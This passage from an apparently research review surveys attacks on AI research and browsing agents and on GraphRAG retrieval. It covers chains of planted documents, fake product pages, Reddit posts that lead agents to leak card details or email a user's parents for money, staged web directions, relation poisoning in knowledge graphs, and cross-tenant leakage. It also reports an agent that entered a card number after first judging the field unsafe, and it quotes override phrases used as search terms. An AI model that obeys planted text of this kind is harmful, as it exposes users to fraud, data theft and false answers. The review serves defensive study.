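Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, attacked gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that writes long reports. The agent searches once to plan subtasks, then searches again for each one. They ran it with three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 for writing and o4-mini for planning. For each of 25 questions, they wrote five documents that together argue for a false or misleading account of the subject. Each document presents its claim as the end of a chain of reasoning and uses the conclusions of earlier documents as premises. If the planning search retrieves some of these documents, the agent may create a subtask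 about the attacker's account, and the searches for that subtask are then more likely to retrieve the rest.

Because a long report can be partly wrong, Pan and colleagues measured how much of it the attack had affected. They extracted 30 claims from each report and used another model to judge which ones matched the planted documents. Each claim had a weight from 4, for a simple fact, to 8, for a claim that frames the whole subject. The contamination score is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all 30. With five planted documents competing against real web pages, the average score was 26.4%, ranging from 14.2% for questions that compared methods to 35.1% for questions about future trends. This score can't be compared with KidnapRAG's success rates, which count whole responses.

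When Pan and colleagues increased the depth of research with three planted documents, contamination stayed between 13% and 16% rather than rising steadily with each extra round. Shallow reports openly adopted the attacker's framing of the subject, while deeper ones included more of the attacker's claims as plain facts, which readers might find harder to spot.

To limit the drift, Pan and colleagues repeated the user's original question whenever the agent wrote follow-up questions. On ten questions, this cut contamination from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports' usefulness score rose from 0.50 to 0.62. The drop in contamination supports their explanation that the attack works partly through the choice of follow-up questions, although ten questions is a small sample.

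In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, however, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a similar defence, tying the agent's searches to the user's question, did not stop their attack. A detector for injected instructions also failed. The attacker invents a measure for comparing products and publishes pages about it that contain no instructions. In 3,520 research runs in an offline test environment, the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection and ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect with the same budget.

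The two results are compatible if the defence blocks only searches that leave the subject of the user's question. A search for a fictional person's quotation has nothing to do with orchids, so a reminder of the question might bring the agent back. But a made-up measure of product quality is relevant to a question about which product to buy. Similarly, suppose someone posts that the service intervals for the P-200 pump are now in the "Torvald schedule", a name nobody else uses. A search for that schedule would return only the poster's pages, but it would look like a sensible step towards answering the engineer's question.

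Luo and colleagues also prompted the agent to verify what it read, which made the attack less successful but the reports clearly less useful. Labelling claims by their origin preserved the reports' quality, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait over several sites.

### Do newer agents recover?

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented brands and planted 770 pages promoting them among 72,039 real web pages. The agents could search and open pages for up to ten rounds before recommending a product. In the simplest version, the planted pages only praised the brand, while the most elaborate version added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm one another. None of the planted pages contained instructions.

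Bi and colleagues compared this process with a single search that gave the model the full text of the top pages, using two of the models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Searching in several steps reduced recommendations of the fake brands for both models, with or without a warning about false information. The reduction remained when they counted only questions on which both methods had exposed the model to the planted pages, so repeated searching can help an agent recover after exposure as well as avoid bad pages. However, the agents became only slightly better at recognising why the evidence was unreliable.

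Recovery was incomplete. In runs where Claude Opus 4.8 saw a fake brand, it recommended the brand 30% of the time in the simplest version and 52% in the most elaborate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 33% and 47%. A warning in the prompt lowered Claude's rates to 17% and 33%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed at 33% in the simplest version and fell only to 43% in the most elaborate.

The warning also made the agents check more often. Across all ten models, the share of exposed runs in which an agent looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, genuine page rose from about 2% to 17%. With the warning in place, Bi and colleagues could identify only 23 runs in which an agent did this after it had started to favour the brand, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. 23 runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the bigger problem is that agents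 check too little, rather than that they ignore what they find.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies attackers who supply a tampered retriever but don't alter the documents, notes that success at one step doesn't guarantee success over a whole search. But an attacker doesn't always need to control the later steps. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents researching related questions keep returning to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker can add a comment to such a page and wait for agents to retrieve it.

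They simulated this on three open research agents by altering the agents' search results. Adding as few as 13 words to one page was enough for the agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic. When a search had returned that text, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the product or place the attacker was promoting. The attacker doesn't need a chain or an invented subject, and doesn't have to know the user's exact question. For simple promotion, this attack looks more practical than KidnapRAG. A chain is more useful when the attacker wants a particular response that the agent would otherwise refuse or correct.

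Evidence from commercial products is limited. Bi and colleagues describe a television investigation in March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it, after which several chatbots recommended it. This shows that real products can accept planted evidence, but not whether the fake reviews changed what the chatbots searched for. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial research agent. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov explain that they would have had to put the poisoned text on the live web for a full test, because OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers.

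## Do web-browsing agents follow planted links?

The comments that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated on popular pages only promoted a product or place, but a comment can also contain a link. An agent that opens it can reach a page where the attacker controls everything, including the forms and download buttons, rather than just a few words. A hostile page can do more than mislead an agent, because many browsing agents can click, type, download files and send email, and some have the user's passwords or card details.

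### How trust passes along a link

Suppose the maintenance engineer asks a browsing agent to order seal kit K7. The agent searches the web, skips several unfamiliar shops and opens a well-known engineering forum. Someone has posted there that a new distributor sells the kit, and has included a link. The agent opens the link and finds an order form.

The forum's reputation was a sensible reason to open it, but is not evidence about the distributor, because anyone with an account could have written the post. By the time the agent reaches the order form, however, its working memory contains the engineer's request, a reputable site, and a post explaining why this page is the next step, so the form looks like part of the same task. If the distributor had appeared among the first search results, the agent might have passed over it with the other unfamiliar shops.

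Restricting the agent to addresses it has already seen, as Anthropic's web fetch tool does, wouldn't prevent this, because the distributor's address appeared on a page the agent had fetched.

### From a forum post to a hostile page

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested this on Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets a Claude model operate a computer, and on a browser agent called MultiOn. They invented a German refrigerator, registered a web address for it, and built a product site with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for credit card details. The site included an instruction for visitors to complete the form if they wanted the full documentation. They then posted links to the site on Reddit. Because the product was obscure, the posts were easy to find and the researchers didn't need to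 flood busy pages with them. KidnapRAG's use of an invented person similarly left its documents with little competition.

Keeping the harmful instructions off Reddit also helped the attack. Moderators had less reason to remove a post that only sent readers elsewhere.

Li and colleagues put addresses and card numbers in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a task. In all 10 counted trials that started on the planted post, Computer Use went to the hostile site and gave away this information. When the researchers gave it the site's URL directly, it did so in none of 10. The first result doesn't include the chance of the agent finding the post, because it started there.

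Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on agents' trust in established platforms. The gap between ten and zero is too large to put down to chance, but the two conditions differed in more than the use of Reddit. The post also included an instruction to go to the site and complete the user's request there, and agents given only the address never saw it. A fairer test would put the same post on an unknown site, or put the link on Reddit without the instruction.

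They compared several versions of the post, and the plainest ones, which had no pictures and gave hardly any reason to visit the site, worked best. The agent evidently needed little persuasion, but this fits either explanation.

In a second test, a post sent the agent to download VPN software from a site that the researchers had deliberately made look suspicious. The agent still downloaded and ran the file in all 10 trials. In a third test, the hostile page told the agent to email the user's parents from the user's account and ask for money or card details, and the agent did so in all 10 trials. MultiOn went offline before the researchers could measure how often the attacks succeeded against it.

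Each test had only ten trials, so a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval. The agent's age is a more important limitation. The results show that a forum post could lead a commercial product to a hostile page in early 2025, but not how often one would succeed now.

### Luring the agent and changing its task

An agent might follow a planted direction but refuse to do anything harmful at the destination. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents followed the direction and whether they then acted harmfully.

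The tests used simulated websites on which the agent had to click from a starting page to a target page six, eight or ten steps away and answer a question about it. Each page offered at most two links to further pages. One page also linked to a restricted area, which was a simplified version of Reddit or of GitLab, a service for storing program code. The attacker wanted the agent to do something harmful there, such as creating an access token and sending it to an outside address. The user's question never required the agent to enter that area.

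The attacker could add text to at most three pages. The text on the starting page was disguised as navigation help and mentioned no other goal. A second text, further along the route, presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for finishing the user's. The last text, on the page that linked to the restricted area, contained instructions to enter the area, carry out the attacker's task, then return and answer the user's question. WebTrap therefore adds a step to the user's task, whereas KidnapRAG replaces that task with the attacker's.

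The main target was an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The table shows the results of one run of each of 24 GitLab tasks at each length. An agent "started" the attacker's task if the same DeepSeek model, used separately as a judge, classified any of the agent's steps as pursuing that task.

| Clicks to the target page | Started attacker's task | Completed attacker's task | Completed user's task | User's task with no attack |
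|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| 8 | 88% | 58% | 42% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 67% | 75% | 96% |

The strongest existing attack, in which the attacker planted a single text and knew the user's exact question, led the agent to complete the attacker's task in 29%, 25% and 58% of runs at the same three lengths. Liu and colleagues report that WebTrap's completion rate across the 42 long tasks on GitLab and Reddit was 71% (95% confidence interval 56% to 83%).

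The researchers ran each of the long tasks three times, for a total of 126 runs. The agent completed the attacker's task in 72 of them. In 60 of those 72, it also answered the user's question correctly, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect anything. With the best existing attack, the agent did both in only 22 runs. At eight clicks, the agent's success on the user's task fell from 92% to 42%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's weaker performance on those tasks, but it completed nearly all of them without an attack.

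The attack relied heavily on its early directions. On the long GitLab tasks, removing the planted text on the starting page cut completion of the attacker's task from 67% to 33%, and removing the middle text cut it to 38%. Removing the last text, which contained the actual order, cut it to 13%. Yet each of these weaker attacks disrupted the user's task more than the full attack did, and the agent completed that task in at most 17% of runs. This may be because an agent that follows only part of a planted route gets lost, but the researchers didn't test this.

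They also found that the further the agent had gone along a path, the more likely it was to continue, whether or not the path was correct. They measured this in a simulated file system, where the agent opened folders instead of web pages. If browsing works the same way, an agent may be more likely to follow a link several steps into a search than the same link at the beginning.

The difference between luring an agent and changing its task is clearest in the tests of defences. These are the results on the long GitLab tasks:

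| Defence | Started attacker's task | Completed attacker's task | Completed user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 67% | 75% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 92% | 29% | 58% |
| Warning repeated at every step | 92% | 13% | 58% |
| User's task reasserted at every step | 100% | 13% | 50% |
| Filter applied to pages that look suspicious | 58% | 4% | 50% |
| Filter applied to every page | 38% | 4% | 58% |

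The warnings and reminders usually stopped the agent from finishing the attacker's task, but hardly ever from starting it. This helps considerably if the harm comes from the final action, but much less if opening the page is itself harmful, as it is when the request for the page already contains private data. Only the filters, which removed suspicious passages before the agent read them, made it much less likely to start the attacker's task. In the file system, the same filters stopped the attack completely, but the agent couldn't complete any of the user's tasks.

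Other models were also vulnerable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent started the attacker's task in every case and completed it in half. With GLM-4.5-Air, it started the task in 92% of cases and completed it in all of those.

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker advantages that would be rare on the open web. A stranger can't usually edit a site's starting page, and a travel site seldom has a link into the user's GitLab account. The planted texts also imitated system messages. In these experiments, the attacker planted only directions for using links the site already had, not new links. WebTrap is therefore better evidence about a site where outsiders can write on many pages, such as a company wiki, than about a chain that runs from one site to another.

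### Newer agents

An agent's response to a hostile page depends on both its model and its harness, the software that turns web pages into input for the model and the model's decisions into clicks. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source harness set-ups, each with seven models, and two commercial agents. Their benchmark, WebTrap Farm, is separate from WebTrap.

Two parts of it concern hostile pages. In 158 tasks, the page might contain planted instructions, in places such as visible text, hidden text or link addresses. In another 187, it might have a deceptive design, such as a misleading pop-up or a form with an unnecessary field for a card number. The researchers gave every task a harmless twin that required the same clicks and typing. They left a task out if the agent avoided the harmful action but also failed the harmless twin, because the agent might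 have been unable to use the page. The table shows how often agents took the harmful action in the remaining tasks.

| System | Prompt injection | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49% | 54% |
| Browser Use, reading text | 35% | 37% |
| Browser Use, reading screenshots | 41% | 36% |
| Agent-E | 25% | 23% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8% | 24% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 40% | 43% |
| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 17% | 22% |
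| Gemini Computer Use (3.7 Flash) | 14% | 26% |

The first six rows are averages over the seven models. Newer models didn't resist planted instructions any better than older ones in these harnesses. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each took the harmful action in 36% of the injection tasks, compared with 31% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models did do better against deceptive designs, where the rate fell from 47% with GPT-4o to 34% with GPT-5.2, and from 34% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23% with Claude Opus 4.5.

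Wu and colleagues included pages that had no hostile text, only an opportunity to do something unsafe. SeeAct took the harmful action on 50% of these pages in the injection set and on 49% of the others. For example, an agent might enter a card number in a course registration form simply because the form had a field for it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alerts the model to an attack, while a plain form gives it no such clue. An ordinary-looking form may therefore work as well as a hidden command for an attacker who has already drawn an agent to a page.

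The same model behaved very differently depending on the harness. Across all the attacks in the benchmark, including harmful requests from users, GPT-4o avoided the harmful action 84% of the time in Agent-E and 43% of the time in Skyvern 2.0. Agent-E extracts the text and elements relevant to the task before its model plans anything, which removes many planted instructions.

Agent-E had its own weakness, however. It divides work between several model roles, and when one role included a planted instruction in its summary of a page, another could treat that summary as a trusted plan. This resembles the way trust passes along a link. When the researchers also gave the planning role the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks that Agent-E stopped at the planning stage rose from 19% to 44% on a sample of 100 tasks involving hostile pages.

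Agents sometimes complied with a risky request after first refusing it. In one run, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that ended with a field for a credit card number. It recognised the field as risky and left it blank, but didn't notice that the form had gone through and tried again. Over repeated attempts, it called the field unsafe, then irrelevant, and finally necessary, and it entered the number even though its instructions not to give out sensitive information hadn't changed.

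These figures are more recent than the ten out of ten that Li and colleagues recorded, but the tasks are too different for the gap to measure progress. Wu and colleagues tested what agents do on a hostile page, not how often a link on a reputable site would bring them there. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also older than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bi and colleagues tested with fake product pages. The problem persisted in commercial agents with built-in safeguards, at rates of 14% to 26%. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem one can solve and leave behind.

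### Hostile sites on the live web

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two hostile sites that the security company found on the public web and used to test 26 models. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, described both campaigns as active in July.

One site posed as the documentation for a Python library that doesn't exist. It told visitors they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker repeated this in off-screen text, which people wouldn't see but an agent might read, and in the structured data that websites provide for search engines.

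Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gives one outcome per model, so the agent might still pay on another attempt with any of the other 22.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to treat it as the official DeBank site and rank it first. This time, Zscaler asked the models which pages they could trust:

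- GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages that didn't include the official site.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.
- No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site.

Two errors are too few to show how much a trusted reference page helps in general, but the result agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that passages leading to the correct answer offset planted ones. The same remedy would be harder to apply to the first site, because an invented software library has no official page to compare with the fake one.

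Both sites relied on search ranking to attract visitors, so their owners had filled them with terms that people and agents might search for. Zscaler's agent didn't have to follow a link from a trusted site to reach them. The test is therefore evidence about how models read hostile pages, and only indirectly about planted links.

The attacker also used links. Zscaler found ten repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that linked to the fake library's site and others like it. The repositories offered tools such as a restaurant booking program and an image downloader. An agent looking for software could find one of them and follow its link to the hostile site. Li and colleagues built the same kind of route with Reddit. Zscaler didn't measure how many agents or people followed the links from GitHub.

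There is no clear evidence that the payment scam has made money from agents. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matching the site's price. Card payments wouldn't appear there. A Zscaler research director told the outlet that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars might fall within an agent's spending limit and not trigger a fraud alert.

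### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, then checked the results by hand.

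Many of the genuine cases were harmless. Some were jokes meant to change an AI assistant's tone, and others were meant to make it add context to a summary or promote the site's business. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several were attempts to make the assistant delete the user's files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments or pranks, and the researchers found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

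The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the significance of the rise is hard to judge. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases can easily miss a polite recommendation of a link to a hostile page.

The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week. It presents instructions that the company's researchers found on live websites, whose aims included financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Forcepoint also searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security. The ten examples confirm that such pages exist, but a search for attacks can't show what fraction of the web contains them or how often agents reach them. Sewani told Infosecurity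 Magazine that the danger depends on what the agent can do, and that an agent that can only summarise pages is at low risk.

One page in Google's scan used a planted link against AI agents. Its hidden text sent AI readers to a second page, which streamed text endlessly. Google's researchers think the site's owner wanted to keep AI systems away by wasting their resources or making them time out.

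## What happens when references are edges in a shared knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph can connect documents written by strangers just because they name the same supplier, colleague or spare part. Nobody has to write a link, so there may be none in the text for a reviewer to find. When several companies or departments share a graph, these connections can lead a user's search into documents the user has no right to read. They can also spread one false statement into the answers to many different questions.

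### From text to graph

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, built a graph of this kind in four steps.

1. A program splits the documents into overlapping chunks, as for a similarity search.
2. An entity recogniser picks out the names of people, companies and products, along with dates and sums of money.
3. The system creates a node for every chunk and every entity, and draws an edge from each chunk to the entities it mentions.
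4. It adds edges between entities where the text states a relation, such as "depends on" or "belongs to".

A hybrid system combines this graph with a similarity search. In Thornton's tests, the system retrieved the ten chunks most similar to the question, looked up the entities they mentioned, and followed edges outward for up to two hops and 100 nodes. It then put everything it gathered into the prompt. Each edge counts as one hop, so getting from the pump manual to the bulletin through their shared K7 node would take two.

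### From a permitted document to a forbidden one

Many RAG systems hold documents for several tenants, meaning customers or departments that shouldn't see one another's files. The similarity search can enforce this separation by considering only chunks with the user's tenant label. But the graph expansion runs after that filter, so without a second check it can reach the whole graph.

Thornton gives the example of an engineer at Acme, a company, who asks what infrastructure the program auth-service depends on. The similarity search returns Acme's own engineering documents, which mention auth-service, so the expansion starts from the auth-service node. One edge leads to CloudCorp, a supplier that several tenants use, and the next leads to confidential incident-response documents from another tenant, Umbrella Security. Umbrella's documents end up in the prompt even though the engineer asked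 an ordinary question and the search began with a permitted document.

This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in a 1988 paper. It occurs when a program uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the graph expander's database account can read every tenant's nodes, and the database checks that account's permissions rather than the engineer's.

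Thornton measures the problem with retrieval pivot risk, or RPR. For a user u, it is the probability that the context S(q) retrieved for a question q contains at least one item that u may not read:

RPR(u) = Pr over q [ S(q) contains an item x that is off limits to u ]

An item is off limits if it belongs to another tenant or its sensitivity level exceeds the user's clearance. In practice, RPR is the share of test questions for which the system retrieves at least one such item.

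Thornton measured it on three collections. The first consisted of 1,000 computer-generated documents for four tenants, covering engineering, finance, human resources and security. The second was 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five groups of departments as tenants. The third was 887 sections of annual reports from 20 companies, with four industries as tenants. These are the results without any planted documents:

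| Collection | Questions | RPR | Off-limits items per question | All items per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated company documents | 350 | 0.954 | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron emails | 200 | 0.695 | 7.1 | 45 |
| Annual reports | 200 | 0.085 | 0.4 | 39 |

With the similarity search alone, RPR was zero on all three. The emails and reports are public, and Thornton assigned the tenant and sensitivity labels, so these rates measure how often the expansion crosses an artificial boundary. Documents on either side of a real company's boundaries might share more names or fewer.

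The RPR stayed high even without shared suppliers and staff. Thornton had written 40 shared entities into the generated documents to imitate those of a real company. After regenerating the collection without them, Thornton still found an RPR of 0.93 on 100 questions designed to cross tenant boundaries, because the entity recogniser had picked up dates, sums of money and generic terms that connected unrelated documents. Putting all 40 back raised the number of off-limits items from 21.5 to 34.5 per question but hardly changed the RPR.

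That result also casts doubt on Thornton's explanation for the differences between the collections. Thornton attributes these differences to how densely entities connect the tenants, and notes that the collections have 40, 19 and 13 known shared entities. But within one collection, increasing the number of shared entities from zero to 40 barely changed RPR. The collections also differ in writing style, tenants and the questions asked, any of which could matter more.

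Thornton also reports that the hybrid system amplified leakage by 160 to 194 times. The similarity search leaked nothing, so Thornton divides by 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero. The first figure is 16.0 / 0.1, and the second is 19.4 / 0.1, from a second set of 150 questions that mentioned shared entities or aimed at other tenants' data. Dividing by 0.5 would have made the first figure 32, and dividing by 0.01 would have made it about 1,600. The more useful result is that the hybrid system retrieved about 16 to 19 unauthorized items per question.

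An attacker can add connections on purpose. In one of Thornton's attacks, 15 planted chunks mention entities from the attacker's tenant alongside entities from the target's, so the software draws edges between them. This attack and three others leaked data on all ten test questions, with about 20.5 off-limits items each. The hostile questions leaked almost as many, 19.4, without planted text, because the limit of 100 nodes capped the total. An attacker who already has an account on such a system therefore gains little by planting text and can just ask about a shared name.

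### Checking access again during expansion

Thornton's remedy is per-hop authorization, which means checking the user's access rights again for the nodes that the expansion reaches. A node v passes only if

v.tenant = the user's tenant, and v.sensitivity ≤ the user's clearance.

With this check, RPR fell to zero on all three collections and under every attack Thornton tried. The check added less than a millisecond to a typical search. On the generated documents, the check left 56 items per question, compared with 110 without it and ten for the similarity search alone.

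The experiment confirms that a lightweight check at this point is enough when the labels are correct, but the RPR of zero follows almost directly from the definitions. The check removes items that belong to another tenant or exceed the user's clearance, and RPR counts exactly those items.

Despite its name, Thornton's version runs once, after the expansion has finished. The search still passes through other tenants' nodes and then discards them, which keeps them out of the prompt but uses up part of the node limit. A stricter program would stop at the first forbidden node. In this graph, it would also stop at every shared entity, because shared entities have an empty tenant label and fail the check. Thornton concedes that removing them all amounts to disabling traversal through entities. The tested program kept extra documents from the user's own tenant because it had already passed through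 the entities before the check ran. A program that stopped at every entity would probably lose most of those documents.

Thornton proposes a finer rule, untested in the study, under which each entity would carry a list of the tenants whose documents mention it. The search could pass through CloudCorp if Acme were on CloudCorp's list, and would check access again at every chunk it reached from there.

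This would still leave a gap, because the prompt describes each entity by its name, type and three of its relations. If one of those relations came from Umbrella's files, such as "Umbrella Security depends on CloudCorp", Acme's engineer could learn about it without receiving any forbidden chunks. RPR wouldn't include this leak, because Thornton doesn't count shared entities as leaked items. To close the gap, the system would have to record which document each relation came from and check access to that document too.

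The check also depends on correct labels. Thornton changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random and, in a separate test, forged tenant labels on the attacker's own planted nodes. Neither change caused a measured leak, but neither test covers an Umbrella file mislabeled as Acme's, which would pass the check. Thornton assumes that the system assigns the labels and that uploaders can't choose them.

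A smaller search can also appear safer than it is. On the generated documents, a limit of 25 nodes prevented all leaks, while a limit of 50 gave an RPR of about 0.66. The smaller limit probably worked only because the search reached it before finding another tenant's chunks. On a different graph, a forbidden chunk might be among the first 25 nodes.

Thornton, the study's only author, generated the documents and wrote the questions, attacks and defence, although the code is public. Thornton writes that LangChain, LlamaIndex and Microsoft's GraphRAG check access only during the similarity search, but the experiments tested a purpose-built system rather than any of those products.

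The main results also count material that reached the prompt, which a model might not repeat in its answer. In a smaller test, Thornton gave several models questions with known leaks and scored how much the leaked names appeared in the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32 on the generated documents, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.08 on the Enron emails. A similar score for leaked facts never exceeded about 0.07. Most of the forbidden material stayed out of the answers, but the questions were not attempts to extract it.

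### Why ordinary poisoning works less well on a graph

Access checks don't help when a document the user is allowed to read contains a false statement. Most research on this problem uses GraphRAG, Microsoft's system for answering questions from a knowledge graph. GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relations from each chunk and write a short description of each. It merges the results into one graph, divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and has the model summarise each community.

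To answer a detailed question, GraphRAG selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question and then ranks their relations. Relations between two selected entities rank above the others, and within each group, relations whose entities have many edges rank higher. The prompt also includes the summaries of the communities that contain the most selected entities.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested the attack by Zou and colleagues, in which each planted text copies a question and states a false answer. In all four subject areas they tested, the attack worked less well on GraphRAG than on a single similarity search. For questions about cyber-security, it succeeded 68.4% of the time on GraphRAG, compared with 97.4% on similarity search. They suggest two reasons. First, when a chunk contains both true and false statements, the model that builds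 the graph tends to extract the true ones. Second, a false answer that appears only in the planted text becomes an entity with few edges, which GraphRAG ranks low. *KEPo* (2026) gives the same explanation, that ordinary planted texts form isolated fragments of the graph.

### Poisoning a relation that many questions share

Liang and colleagues then designed GRAGPoison, an attack for graphs that targets relations several questions depend on. In their example, the answers to both "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" depend on which technique Stuxnet uses. The true relation in their graph is "Stuxnet uses DLL Injection". If the attacker can replace it with "Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing", both answers will describe measures against the wrong technique.

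The attacker can't see the graph or the existing documents, and can only add text. The attack has three steps.

1. A language model breaks each target question into the relations it probably depends on. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats this until every question has a target.
2. For each chosen relation, the attacker plants three short texts that replace it with a false one. A bare contradiction might alert the model, so the texts present the change as news: since a certain date, Stuxnet no longer uses DLL Injection, because of an update.
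3. The attacker invents supporting facts about five further entities and connects them to both Stuxnet and Process Hollowing. This gives the false relation more edges and a dense community around it, which are the features that GraphRAG's ranking rewards.

In the pump example, the attacker might replace "the P-200 uses seal kit K7" with "since March, the P-200 uses seal kit K9". This could change the answers to questions about service intervals, prices and suppliers, and the attacker would not have to guess how anyone would word the questions.

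Each test set contained about 300 questions. The table shows how often the attacks produced a wrong answer when GPT-4o wrote the planted texts. The last column counts only answers that matched the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

| Subject | Zou and colleagues, single search | Zou and colleagues, GraphRAG | GRAGPoison, GraphRAG | GRAGPoison, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
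| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 74.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% |

Counting any wrong answer as a success can inflate the attack's success rate, because the system also makes ordinary mistakes. The last column shows that this effect is small, since an ordinary mistake would rarely match the attacker's chosen answer. The 98% success rate in the paper's abstract matches the results of tests where the attacker knew which relations each question used.

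GRAGPoison restored attack success on GraphRAG to about the level the older attack reached on a single search. The graph's protection therefore held only against attackers who didn't adapt to it. The graph also let each poisoned relation affect several target questions, between 2.3 and 3.4 on average, and the attack needed 16% to 32% less planted text per question than the older one. Both advantages depend on the questions sharing relations. Questions the attacker hadn't targeted kept the same answers.

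Adding three supporting facts to each false relation raised the attack's success by 40% to 60%, while going from five to ten added only about 1%. Removing the dates from the false news lowered success by an average of 18 percentage points. The later attack by Lu and colleagues also presents its falsehood as an update, so this technique works on single searches as well.

Rewording the users' questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most three points, because a reworded question still depends on the same relation. When Liang and colleagues instead labeled the planted text as less trustworthy than the rest, the success rate on general knowledge fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. To use this defense, an operator would first have to know which sources to label.

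*KEPo* describes a similar attack, in which the attacker invents a history of how a fact changed over time. An attacker with several target questions also links the communities planted for each one, so that they reinforce each other.

### Changing a few words of existing text

An attacker may not need to add any documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested two attacks that only edit text already in the collection, as someone might edit a Wikipedia article.

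The first attack targets particular questions. The attacker looks for a community in which the question's main entity has many connections and the summary is short, so that a small edit will change much of what the model reads. The attacker then ranks the chunks about that entity and its neighbours by how central they are in the graph (weight 0.5), how similar they are to the question (0.3), and how emotional their wording is (0.2). GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the system's graph, but computing these scores requires one, so the attacker would presumably have to build a copy from the same text.

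The paper tests this method on *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises. The method succeeded on 93.1% of questions about the book and 91.3% on average across the three texts, compared with 70.4% for the method of Zou and colleagues. Rewriting one chunk was enough for 55.8%, and rewriting three was enough for 91.2%. The number of changed words averaged 155 for the book and more than 300 for each article. The 48-word case that the paper highlights was the minimum.

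The second attack damages the graph as a whole. GraphRAG must identify "the P-200", "the pump" and "it" as the same thing before it can attach facts from different chunks to one node. The attacker replaces some of these expressions with vaguer ones, such as "the unit". A reader would still understand the text, but the software might create two nodes and lose the path between them. Changing 32 to 60 words per text lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG, a similar system. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to these connections lowered it only to 85% on both.

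Wen and colleagues also report that only 28% of the edges in GraphRAG's graph of one article remained after the attack. The attack changed sixty words, which seems too few to account for all of the lost edges. A language model builds the graph and may extract different relations each time it processes the same text. A second graph built from the unedited article would have shown how much of the change was due to the attack. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of damage, although it was measured on 20 to 30 questions per text.

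Filters that looked for unnatural or suspicious chunks caught almost none of the edits. This is unsurprising for the second attack, because each edited sentence is harmless and the damage appears only when the software tries to join the chunks.

### Writing to the graph directly

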